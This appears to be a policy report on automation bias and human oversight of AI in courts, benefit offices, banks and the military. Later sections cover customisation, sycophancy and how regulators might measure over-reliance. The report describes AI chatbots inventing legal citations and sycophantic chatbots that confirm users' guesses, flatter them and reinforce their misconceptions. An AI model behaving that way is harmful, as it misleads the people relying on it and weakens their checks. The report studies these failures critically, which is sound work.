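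Many people in the database had no lawyer. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Vaquill AI's count. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, puts their share of British incidents at 64%, counting both suspected and confirmed cases. English judges may tell these people that they are responsible for what they submit, which gives them a reason to check it, but they may not know where to look up a case.

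Some courts require lawyers to label work they produced with AI, so that judges know which briefs to examine. The journalist Joe Patrice told KIOS that such labels will soon be useless, because AI is becoming part of almost all legal software and diligent lawyers would have to label everything. A rule requiring every filer to verify that cited authorities exist avoids this problem, since it applies whatever tool the filer used. UNC Law Library reports that one US state has recently added such a requirement to its court rules.

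### Judges

A fictitious citation can do more damage in a judge's order than in a lawyer's filing because the order takes effect. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order in which a federal judge in Mississippi blocked state limits on teaching about diversity. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, quoted invented passages of the legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court explained that a law clerk had used generative AI and that the draft should never have been published, but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 the appeals court set aside the later injunction and assigned the case to a different judge. An Oklahoma judge has also admitted that one of his orders contained two fictitious citations from ChatGPT.

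*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) makes judges in England and Wales personally responsible for material in their name and tells them always to read the underlying documents. It advises against using AI for legal research that they cannot verify, but accepts it for summarising long texts.

A judge who reads the documents herself can catch omissions that she could not detect from the summary alone, such as a witness's change of story. But a summary saves her little time if she reads everything, so she may be tempted to read only the parts it mentions. The guidance also does not tell her to read the file before the summary, and if she reads the summary first, it may shape what she looks for in the file.

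Outsiders can hardly check whether a judge followed the guidance, because judges in England and Wales generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A party who suspects that a summary misled the judge has only the judgment to go on.

In October 2026 the senior judiciary issued its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), which says that AI will support judicial decisions without replacing them, under strict safeguards and "robust testing". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), pilots include transcription and document summarising. The pilots would be a good opportunity to give judges summaries with planted errors and count how many they catch.

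The US federal courts sent interim guidance to all their judges and staff in July 2025. It warns against delegating decisions to AI and recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces. Binding rules look less likely. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reports that officials are close to shelving their work on AI rules, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. The Administrative Office also told the Senate in 2025 that it did not systematically track cases in which judges had taken action over the use of AI in filings. The best-known count of such cases therefore comes from one researcher in France, who depends partly on tips.

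### Officials without room to disagree

An official who reviews a benefit decision has no opposing counsel to catch her mistakes, and she may not be free to correct the ones she finds. Both problems contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits affair. For years the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay entire benefits, in some cases tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

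From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to score applications by risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. Amnesty International's 2021 report on the affair, *Xenophobic Machines*, found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high, and that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official who knew this could have objected, but one who saw only the score could either trust it or search the whole file for a possible explanation.

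*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the affair, dealt mainly with the law and the campaign against fraud, not with the model. Parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs lost the whole benefit, and the committee found that this approach left no room for individual circumstances. It blamed ministers, parliament, civil servants and the administrative courts, which had upheld the approach for years. Officials who disagreed made little difference. In 2017 a legal adviser in the benefits office wrote that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

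Automation bias was not the main cause of the affair. An official who recognised a bad score could stop an unnecessary investigation, but once an investigation found a small error, she had to apply the same harsh rule as other officials. A duty to review the model's output would therefore have addressed only part of the harm.

A law New York State passed in December 2024 barred state agencies from using automated systems without "continued and operational meaningful human review" in delivering public assistance or in other decisions with a material effect on people's rights or welfare (*N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402*). Insurance Journal (2024) gives decisions on unemployment benefits and childcare assistance as examples. Reviewers had to be trained, understand the system's risks and limitations, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions (*N.Y. State Tech. Law § 401*).

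The Dutch officials did not understand why the model flagged an application, so their review would probably have fallen short of this definition. The authority to change a decision also matters in practice. In the Polish job centres, managers discouraged changes to the algorithm's results. But this authority covers only the system's decision, so a New York official who thought the benefit rules themselves unjust would have been in the same position as her Dutch colleagues. The definition also does not require that reviewers have enough time, that they look at cases the system passed over, or that anyone test whether they catch errors.

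In 2025 the legislature gave section 402 a new heading about disclosing the automated tools used in employment decisions, which the New York State Senate reproduces in a later bill. Another 2025 bill would have extended the review duty to counties, cities and school districts. Its first version, published by the New York State Senate, repeated the 2024 definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, and Williams, in *NY Gov Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards*, noted that it was unclear whether she had done so in exchange for later revisions. According to BillTrack50 (2026), an amending act that repealed some of the bill's provisions became law on 13 February 2026. New York appears to have moved from requiring review towards requiring disclosure, which tells the public that a system exists but does not make officials question it.

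Other states are still adding rules. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts more than 100 new state AI laws by 1 July, on all subjects, despite federal efforts to limit them. An Illinois bill, the *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would combine continuous review with impact assessments. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana have built up impact assessments, review duties and inventories of AI systems.

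Spatola argues that such laws may wrongly treat a person's presence as evidence that she is exercising judgement. In his research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When the system then gave wrong guidance, they were worse at spotting even obvious errors. An agency that buys software to save time is likely to choose the kind that gives direct answers. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff still detect failures after using a system for a long time, and to monitor over-reliance while the system is in use. None of the New York texts quoted above required this, although such a test would have cost an agency much less than the errors it could reveal.

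### Banks: test the model, name the manager

Banks have used statistical models for decades to set credit limits and estimate losses, and supervisors treat a faulty model as a financial risk. In 2011 guidance, American regulators asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by informed people independent of its developers. These people need incentives to object, the competence to do so well, and enough influence to have the model changed. The Dutch legal adviser was competent but did not have enough influence.

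In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out similar expectations in its statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, grade them by importance, have independent staff validate them, give a senior manager overall responsibility, and document when staff use their judgement to adjust a model's result. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that in October 2025 the PRA discussed with risk managers from 21 firms how to apply the statement to AI.

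These rules go further than those for lawyers or officials because they require someone to look for errors before harm occurs. But they mainly test the model. A validator can run last year's loan applications through a new scoring model and compare its predictions with what borrowers repaid, but this will not show whether loan officers stopped reading the files once a score appeared on the screen.

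Even her comparison is incomplete, because the bank sees which approved customers default but never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. If a model wrongly gives low scores to people who have recently moved to the country, and officers refuse them all, the bank's records will not show the mistake. The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, though it would lose money on those who default. When a credit agency calculates the score, as SCHUFA did, the manager responsible for the lending may not know how the model works.

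The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers, uses a broader definition of an AI system in its testing. According to QA Financial's *BoE moves to test AI risks*, the definition includes "governance and human in the loop considerations" as well as the model. "Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in each decision, usually by approving it. Under the FCA's definition, a test of a lending tool should include the loan officers who use it.

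Regulators have begun to doubt how much such approval is worth. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February 2026 that financial firms had told the Bank of England that traditional controls were under strain as generative AI and agents moved into core processes. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

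The case for this view is strong where there are too many decisions for people to check. If a bank's AI assesses a million card payments a day, spending ten seconds on each would take staff about 2,800 hours a day. Pretending that staff review them all would hide the risk. A senior manager can decide how the system works, how many staff to hire and when to switch it off. Most reviewers control none of these things, so making senior managers responsible also avoids blaming reviewers for conditions their employer set.

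But making a senior manager accountable does not catch individual errors. An applicant wrongly refused a loan still needs someone to review her file, and Article 22 of the GDPR may give her a right to that review. The manager will act on uncritical approval only if she hears about it, and the figures she usually sees, such as losses and processing times, may even improve when staff stop questioning the system. A bank should therefore not drop the reviewer merely because it has named a manager.

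The FSB's consultation report of 10 June 2026 combines them. According to Freshfields' *AI in financial services* (2026), the report makes the board and senior management ultimately accountable for a bank's use of AI and describes six forms of human oversight. These range from approving every decision to high-level command, and include a "kill switch" and a way for customers to contest results. Banks should choose among them based on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is. Like the general frameworks, this list leaves out how likely staff are to over-rely on the system. One of the six forms has people handle only the exceptions. This saves work, but staff can't catch errors of omission because they never see a case that the system wrongly treats as routine. The FSB offers its twelve practices as options, which bind nobody unless a national regulator adopts them.

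### Armed forces

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in February 2023, is unusual in naming automation bias. Paragraph G asks states to train the personnel who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, make judgements that fit the context, and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. It applies to intelligence analysis, payroll and promotions as well as weapons, according to Steene and Jenks (2023), a commentary of the same title written partly by an official who helped to develop the Declaration.

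Paragraph G addresses commanders as well as operators, which matters because a commander may approve a target that an operator has already accepted from the system. It also aims for more than awareness of the bias, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act asks only that reviewers can stay aware of it. But the only remedy Paragraph G names is training. Steene and Jenks write that sufficient understanding of a system will mitigate the bias. The evidence for this is weak, since training in Skitka's experiment did not reduce errors of omission. Training also cannot make up for haste. Even well-trained officers, if given only seconds to approve each target, would probably not have time to find out that the software had failed to mark a building as a hospital.

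Paragraph G does not mention the opposite error of trusting the machine too little, but its reference to appropriate judgements could cover it. Training officers only to distrust the machine could also lead to deaths, as the *Vincennes* case shows.

Other paragraphs may help indirectly. States should give each system well-defined uses, test it rigorously throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They should also check that critical safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, but that provision does not cover their use, which is when uncritical approval occurs.

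The Declaration's main limit is that it is not legally binding. Its defenders can answer that many states endorse a voluntary text that they would not accept as a treaty, and that the law of armed conflict binds them anyway. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can be held responsible under that law even if an AI recommended it. But no outside body checks whether states train their personnel. The Declaration says a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its systems, and endorsing states promise only to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done. Each state decides what is appropriate, and few will want to reveal how often their officers approve wrong targets.

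### How the four compare

| Field | Who is answerable | What that person must check | Does anyone measure the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | The lawyer who signs | That cited cases exist and support the argument | Partly: opponents and judges find errors, but nobody knows the rate |
| Judges | The judge | The underlying documents and any AI output | Rarely: mainly when a party notices an error |
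| Public bodies, under New York's 2024 text | The agency, acting through trained reviewers | The system's decisions | No: the definition requires no test of reviewers |
| Banks in the UK | A senior manager | The soundness of the model, through independent staff | Yes for models, seldom for the people who use them |
| Armed forces | Operators and commanders | Whether the system suits the situation | Not publicly |

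Banks have the best arrangements for testing models, mainly because supervisors require independent validation. Courts are the best at exposing people who did not check AI output, mainly because the opposing party can read the whole document and gains from finding a false citation. Accountability plays a smaller part in both. A parent flagged by a risk model has just as much reason to find an error, but she usually sees neither the score nor the reasons for it. A state law could narrow this gap for claimants by requiring agencies to tell them that a system flagged them and why. The official's review would then face something closer to the challenge an opposing party provides in court.

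## Does customising an AI system change its user's judgement, and what do rules say about it?

Many AI systems no longer behave the same way for every user, though the rules described so far mostly assume that they do. Customisation means changing how an AI system behaves or appears for a user or organisation, whether they set it or the system adapts by itself. It often changes how people feel about a system, but there is less evidence that it makes them accept more wrong answers. The best of that evidence concerns systems that tend to agree with their users. Few rules address either effect, and the laws aimed most directly at systems that adapt to people do not cover the workplace.

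### Three kinds of customisation

In the hospital example, the radiologist might choose a setting that makes the software write short reports in plain language. The software might adapt to her by listing small shadows last because she usually dismisses them. The hospital might configure the software by putting its logo on the screen, giving it standing instructions, or choosing the score above which it flags a scan.

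A person who has customised an AI tool may treat its output as partly her own and judge it less critically. A system that adapts to its user may come to confirm what the user already believes, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. An employer's logo on a tool may lead staff to assume that the employer has checked its answers.

An organisation can also change which errors the system makes by adjusting the threshold at which it flags a case. Suppose 40 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. At a low threshold, the software flags 36 of the 40 and 90 healthy scans. At a higher one, it flags 30 of the 40 and 30 healthy scans. Raising the threshold cuts the number of flagged scans from 126 to 60, but the software misses six more tumours. If the radiologist reads only the flagged scans, she will miss them too, however alert she is. The experiments below tested branding, tailoring and agreement, but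 none tested thresholds, which could matter more.

### Settings the user chooses

The idea that customising makes people gullible predates chatbots. *Trust issues* (2016), a Pennsylvania State University press release, describes an experiment by Hyunjin Kang and S. Shyam Sundar in which 146 people set up a page on a web portal, either designing their own or copying a design. They then read a message about sunscreen or milk from either a doctor or a non-expert. People who had designed their own page processed the information less systematically, and those who identified more strongly with their page found the messages more persuasive. Sundar's explanation is that people who customise start to see themselves as the source rather than the audience.

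The experiment measured persuasion, which is harmless when the message is sound, and it involved no AI. A later experiment from the same university used AI, and its results were less worrying. In *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi had 194 people ask Google's chatbot Gemini four controversial health questions. One group used Gemini as it was, another could customise its answers, and a third had to. Customising gave people a greater sense of control, which made Gemini seem more credible. The sense of control also increased their intention to check facts. Credibility did not reduce that intention, although the researchers had expected it to.

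People who intend to check may not do so, and many people in the web-search experiment described earlier never opened an ordinary website. The Gemini result therefore doesn't show that customisers catch more errors, but it also gives no reason to restrict users' settings.

A sense of ownership may affect a user's judgement more after the system has made a mistake. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Song and colleagues in which people who had customised an AI felt a stronger sense of ownership and forgave its failures more readily. Seeing errors is one of the few things that reliably lowers trust, so people who excuse them may over-rely on the system for longer.

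Skjuve and colleagues surveyed 169 people who had made lasting changes to a chatbot, for example through standing instructions. Some wanted companionship or a tool that felt like an extension of themselves, while others told the AI to challenge them. Settings can therefore reduce over-reliance as well as increase it. The researchers also warn of "pseudo-autonomy", the illusion of controlling a system whose limits the company still decides. A user who asks for pushback may believe she has an independent critic when she has only changed the chatbot's tone.

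### Answers tailored to the user

Chatbots can store a user's occupation and interests and frame their answers accordingly. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether such tailoring makes an assistant harder to resist. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier, and about experts who recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve that budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again.

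The assistant used the same arguments with everyone but presented them in four ways. Its tone was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis, and its explanations were either generic or tailored to the participant's work or hobbies. Persuasion was measured by how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. The neutral, untailored version persuaded people most. Warmth or tailoring alone reduced the fall by about 7 points, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version.

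Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version of the assistant, and the differences between versions were not statistically detectable. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. So a plain assistant with no information about its users could turn more than half of the initial approvers against expert advice.

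Yazan and colleagues had no group without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. Neither side had the right answer, so the switches show influence but not over-reliance. Participants had nothing at stake, and the experiment could also have missed small effects. People who rated their own AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but followed it more often. This is awkward for rules on training, such as the duty to support AI literacy under Article 4 of the AI Act, which assumes that knowledge makes people use AI more carefully.

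Other research on tailoring is divided. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of 77,000 people that found personalisation ineffective, and another in which GPT-4, when given personal information about people, persuaded them better than human debaters did. The results may differ partly because the systems tailored different things. In a third study they cite, matching explanations to each user's own criteria for deciding raised agreement with AI advice in two of three tasks. Such matching changes the substance of an answer, whereas explaining flood barriers with analogies from someone's hobby changes only the style, so a rule against tailored style would probably achieve little.

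### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy changes the substance of an AI system's answers, and Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that it can mislead even a person who weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose a hidden rule produces sets of three numbers, and a user has seen 2-4-6. She thinks two rules are equally likely: a narrow one, "even numbers that go up by two", and a broad one, "any three even numbers". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the narrow rule allow 10 sets and the broad rule 100, including those 10.

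She tells a chatbot that she suspects the narrow rule, and it gives her the example 8-10-12. This set has a 1-in-10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1-in-100 chance under the broad one, so by Bayes' rule her belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91%. But the example is worthless as evidence, because the chatbot chose it to fit her guess. If the broad rule is true, a set drawn at random from those that follow it would have contradicted her guess nine times in ten.

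Batista and Griffiths prove a general version. Write *p*(*h* | *d*₀) for the belief in a hypothesis *h* after the first evidence *d*₀, and *d*₁ for the example from the chatbot. Averaged over users who each share a guess drawn from their beliefs,

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

In the example, half the users guess the narrow rule and end up 91% sure of it. The other half guess the broad rule. Nine in ten of them see a set that rules out the narrow rule, while the other one in ten see a set that happens to fit it and become 91% sure of the narrow rule. The average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 50%, so the group as a whole has learned nothing, yet 95% of users have become surer of their first guess.

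In the experiment, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and 557 people tried to find it. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the next set of numbers. When the sets came from a random list, 29.5% found the rule. When the chatbot chose them with no special instructions, 5.9% did, compared with 8.4% when it was told to confirm people's guesses. The chatbot with no special instructions raised people's confidence about as much as the confirming one. The confidence comparisons are less reliable because 16.1% of the random group never gave a final rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses.

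People often consult chatbots in a similar way at work. A doctor who types "Could this be Lyme disease?" has stated a hypothesis. If the chatbot replies with a list of the symptoms that fit, she will become more confident in that hypothesis without having ruled anything out.

The effect also appears in personal matters. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic AI endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. Compared with the other group, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. The version published in *Science* under the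 same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all, and that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The closest test of over-reliance comes from technical work, because nobody can say for certain who was right in a quarrel. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugged machine-learning code with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot. The more sycophantic version reinforced their misconceptions, led them to over-rely on it and left them with poor results. Most of them did not notice the sycophancy, which is a problem for any rule that relies on the reviewer to spot it.

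### Evidence that sycophancy does less harm

The largest experiment, reported in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), points the other way. It gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give away and how to update a probability. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given argument when that argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and became slightly more accurate on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the opposite.

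The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with a more independent one. An adviser who tends to agree with you can be better than none and still worse than an impartial one. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this, because a version made more sycophantic lost most or all of the benefit. The comparison with a more independent chatbot is usually the relevant one for a regulator, because a provider can often change how readily its system agrees without withdrawing it.

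Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, show that instructions alone can greatly change a model's accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions and repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions. It was accurate 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree at almost any cost. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions and 198 improve their emails with one of the four versions. People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But which version they used made no detectable difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their emails.

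The two studies with users provide little evidence about over-reliance because neither task had many factual errors to catch. They are more informative about incentives. A company that makes its assistant keep its position when users disagree may lose customers' approval, even if the assistant becomes more accurate.

Users don't want unlimited flattery, however. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions scored significantly better than the standard one. In Carro (2024), *Flattering to Deceive*, 100 people answered factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died, with either ordinary ChatGPT or a version told always to agree. They kept using and following ordinary ChatGPT in 94% of cases and the agreeable version in 58%. These results would make sense if users like roughly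 as much agreement as commercial models now offer. If so, market pressure may prevent the crudest flattery but leave the milder sort that users don't notice.

A system's memory can make the problem grow with use. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five language models with three memory systems, which extract notes from past conversations for later use. When simulated users expressed misconceptions, models with these memory systems gave in to them more often than models that reread the whole conversation. The extraction step was a large part of the cause, perhaps because the notes keep what the user believes and drop the context that would correct it. The tests involved no human users, but they raise a problem for approval, because a regulator who tests a new account may find the system more independent than it is after a clerk has used it for six months.

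### The organisation's name on the screen

A German university offered its students and staff a chatbot with the university's logo and colours. It ran mainly on GPT-4o, the model that also powered ChatGPT at the time. Hannig, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 people there, 116 of whom regularly used both chatbots and could compare them.

| Average answer of the 116, on a scale from 1 to 5 | University's chatbot | ChatGPT |
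|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 3.60 | 3.08 |
| Concern about privacy | 2.38 | 3.61 |
| Having noticed invented facts | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Own caution, such as checking outside sources | 4.18 | 4.13 |

The first three differences are large and statistically significant. The last is not, so people trusted the university's chatbot more without reporting less caution. The caution score is weak evidence, though, because its three questions did not measure one consistent thing.

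Hannig and colleagues also tested both systems on 50 questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave false answers to 25 and ChatGPT to 19. So users may have noticed fewer errors in the university's chatbot even though it made at least as many. The gap of six answers could easily be chance, however, and by a standard calculation, confirming the same difference in error rates would take about 260 questions per system.

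The survey also does not show that the logo caused the extra trust. The university's chatbot had better privacy protection, which may have given people good reason to trust it more. ChatGPT also displayed a warning about errors in its chat window, while the university's chatbot did not. If the university's authority had increased trust in its chatbot, the gap in trust should have been larger among people who trusted the university more, but it was about the same regardless of that trust. Among people who used only one of the chatbots, trust did not differ significantly. An experiment that randomly varied the logo on otherwise identical chatbots would show whether the logo itself increases trust.

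### Hypercustomisation and what regulators can see

Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Hypercustomization Capabilities*, use "hypercustomization" for the next step, in which a system continually tailors its responses to people's stated and inferred preferences. They warn that this can reinforce biases and false beliefs, and so add to misinformation and polarisation. They present an argument about risk rather than a new experiment, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results give reason to doubt that the effect on polarisation is general.

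Their account of the obstacles to governing such systems is more widely useful. They name four: the applications lack transparency, outsiders can't see how the systems interact with users, users over-rely on them, and warning messages don't work well. Customisation worsens the second obstacle most. An inspector who questions a bank's assistant learns only how it answers the inspector. It may answer a customer with a long history differently, and no sample of published outputs will include her conversation.

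Financial regulators already face this problem in sales. *Hyperpersonalisation*, from the Dutch markets authority (AFM), describes firms that tailor the content, tone, order and design of what each customer sees, sometimes using an algorithm that makes choices no person made. If each customer sees a different screen, approving one version protects few of them. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, which draws on a workshop with policymakers and behavioural scientists, discusses regulating such systems by their outcomes, using evidence on how people behave with them.

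Part of this is easy to do. A regulator could require a firm to run the same case through its system several times, changing only the user's stated opinion or account history, and to report how often the recommendation changes. This test could show, without a study of radiologists, that a system fails because it calls a shadow harmless for a radiologist who thinks it harmless and calls the same shadow suspicious for one who is worried.

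### When customising makes an organisation a provider

An organisation that customises an AI system can take on the legal duties of the company that built it. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or another party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently,
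- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk, or
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

Article 25 belongs to the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed, so it does not apply yet.

The first condition happens to fit the worry about borrowed authority. A hospital that puts its own name on the scan-reading software would be responsible for the software's design, including the Article 14 requirement that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The hospital could avoid this responsibility by contract, but its logo would influence its radiologists in the same way. The condition doesn't cover a university that brands a general chatbot, because such chatbots are not normally high-risk. If the university then told lecturers to grade exams with it, the third condition would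 probably apply.

The second condition is narrower than one might expect. A modification is substantial only if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose, and if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. If the software company offers a range of thresholds and has assessed them all, the hospital can choose the highest and remain a deployer, even though the system will then miss more patients with tumours. The same applies to changes in a system that keeps learning, if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them. Article 25 will therefore rarely apply to the two changes most likely to affect judgement, which are a shift in what the system flags and a gradual drift towards the user's opinions.

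A firm that becomes a provider may also struggle to meet a provider's duties. The original provider must give the firm the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. If a recruitment agency breaks a chatbot company's terms by using the chatbot to rank applicants, the agency could owe all of a provider's duties while knowing little about the system.

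### Multi-purpose assistants in high-risk work

How often that happens will depend partly on how companies advertise their assistants. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), an assistant itself counts as high-risk under the draft if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service ruling out such uses is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting job applications.

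DLA Piper reads the draft as mostly confirming that whoever directs an assistant to a high-risk task carries the burden, with a presumption against providers that market their products for everything. These two parts fit together awkwardly because Article 25 shifts the duties to a firm that turns a system into a high-risk one. If the assistant was already high-risk because of its marketing, the firm has not changed its classification, and on a literal reading it would remain a deployer. The recruitment agency's duties might then depend on the provider's advertising, which the agency may never have seen.

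The presumption benefits people who review AI output. A chatbot company can change how readily its assistant agrees with users, and the agency can do little about it. Making the company a provider of a high-risk system would subject the system's design to Article 14. But companies could respond by excluding high-risk uses in all their materials, and employees would probably keep using the assistants anyway. Neither side can plan around the guidelines while they remain a draft.

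Article 5 of the AI Act could also apply to sycophancy in any setting. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that agrees too easily would seldom meet that test, because a regulator would have to show both a manipulative or deceptive technique and actual or likely significant harm.

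### Companion laws

Lawmakers have regulated adaptive systems most directly when those systems act as companions. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

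New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It defines them partly by customisation, as systems that remember earlier conversations and preferences to personalise the exchange. Operators must have a procedure for signs of suicide or self-harm. They must also tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, both at the start and every three hours of continued use.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft measures for comment on services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. The draft required providers to intervene when users showed signs of dependence, to prompt a break after two hours of continuous use, and to obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to minors. It also barred providers from designing services to replace users' social contacts or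 control their psychology. That ban comes closer to regulating the adaptation itself than either American law does. The final text may differ from the draft.

| Rule | Status | Whom it protects | Does it reach work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | People affected by high-risk systems | Yes |
| EU draft guidelines on multi-purpose assistants | Non-binding draft | The same | Yes |
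| California, Senate Bill 243 | In effect since January 2026 | Consumers, with extra duties towards minors | No: it exempts bots used only for business operations, productivity or internal research |
| New York, AI companion law | In effect since November 2025 | Consumers of any age | No: it exempts systems used solely for internal purposes or employee productivity |
| China, measures on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | The public, with extra duties towards minors | Hardly: it covers emotional interaction |

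The exemptions make sense for laws that aim to prevent isolation and self-harm. But New York defines a companion by its memory and personal manner, which are also common in general assistants that people use for work. A social worker might spend months discussing a difficult family with such an assistant, which has stored her view that the children are safe. If the companion laws covered her, the assistant would have to remind her that it was a machine, which she already knew. None of the laws would require the operator to check whether the assistant had begun to repeat her opinion.

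## How can a regulator measure over-reliance and prove a breach?

A regulator can measure over-reliance only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong, and organisations rarely record that. They can usually report how often reviewers agreed with the system and how long each review took, and some also ask reviewers how much they trust it. A careless reviewer can look the same as a careful one on all of these measures. The most practical way to tell them apart is to insert known errors into the system's outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Even a reliable count may not settle a legal case, because it covers many decisions and a lawsuit often concerns only one.

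### Counting agreement and errors

Four rates recur in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed:

- The agreement rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer accepts. The override rate is the rest.
- The switch rate is the share of her initial disagreements with the system in which she then adopts its answer.
- The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that she accepts.
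- The under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that she rejects.

Over-reliance and under-reliance are *a* and *b* in the formula from the hospital example. An organisation can calculate the agreement rate from its logs, but it needs to know the correct answers to calculate *a* and *b*.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to check 1,000 claims and the AI gets 50 wrong. Reviewer A overrides exactly those 50. Reviewer B overrides 50 correct outputs and accepts all the wrong ones. Reviewer C accepts every output.

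| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
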